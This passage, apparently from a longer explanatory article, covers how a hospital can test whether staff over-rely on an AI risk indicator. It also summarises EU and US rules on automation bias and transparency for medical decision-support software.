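The hospital could hide the light for a random 5% of predictions and compare what staff do with and without it, because counting errors doesn't show whether they still use the light well. On those predictions, the screen could show grey with the words "not shown". The hospital should also repeat the silent run and the test on past patients whenever the developer changes the model, and repeat the reader study if the display changes.

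### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly and decide not to use it. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. AI in medical devices that need certification by an outside body is generally considered high-risk, but as of late 2026 these requirements do not yet apply to such devices.

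American rules are less direct. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. A coloured light without an explanation gives clinicians little to review. A 2024 federal rule required developers of certified health record software to give users information about how predictive tools were built and tested, including for fairness, but in December 2025 the government proposed removing that requirement.

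None of these provisions specifies a test of whether clinicians reject more wrong advice when they see an indicator. A hospital that wants such evidence has to ask the seller for it or run its own study.
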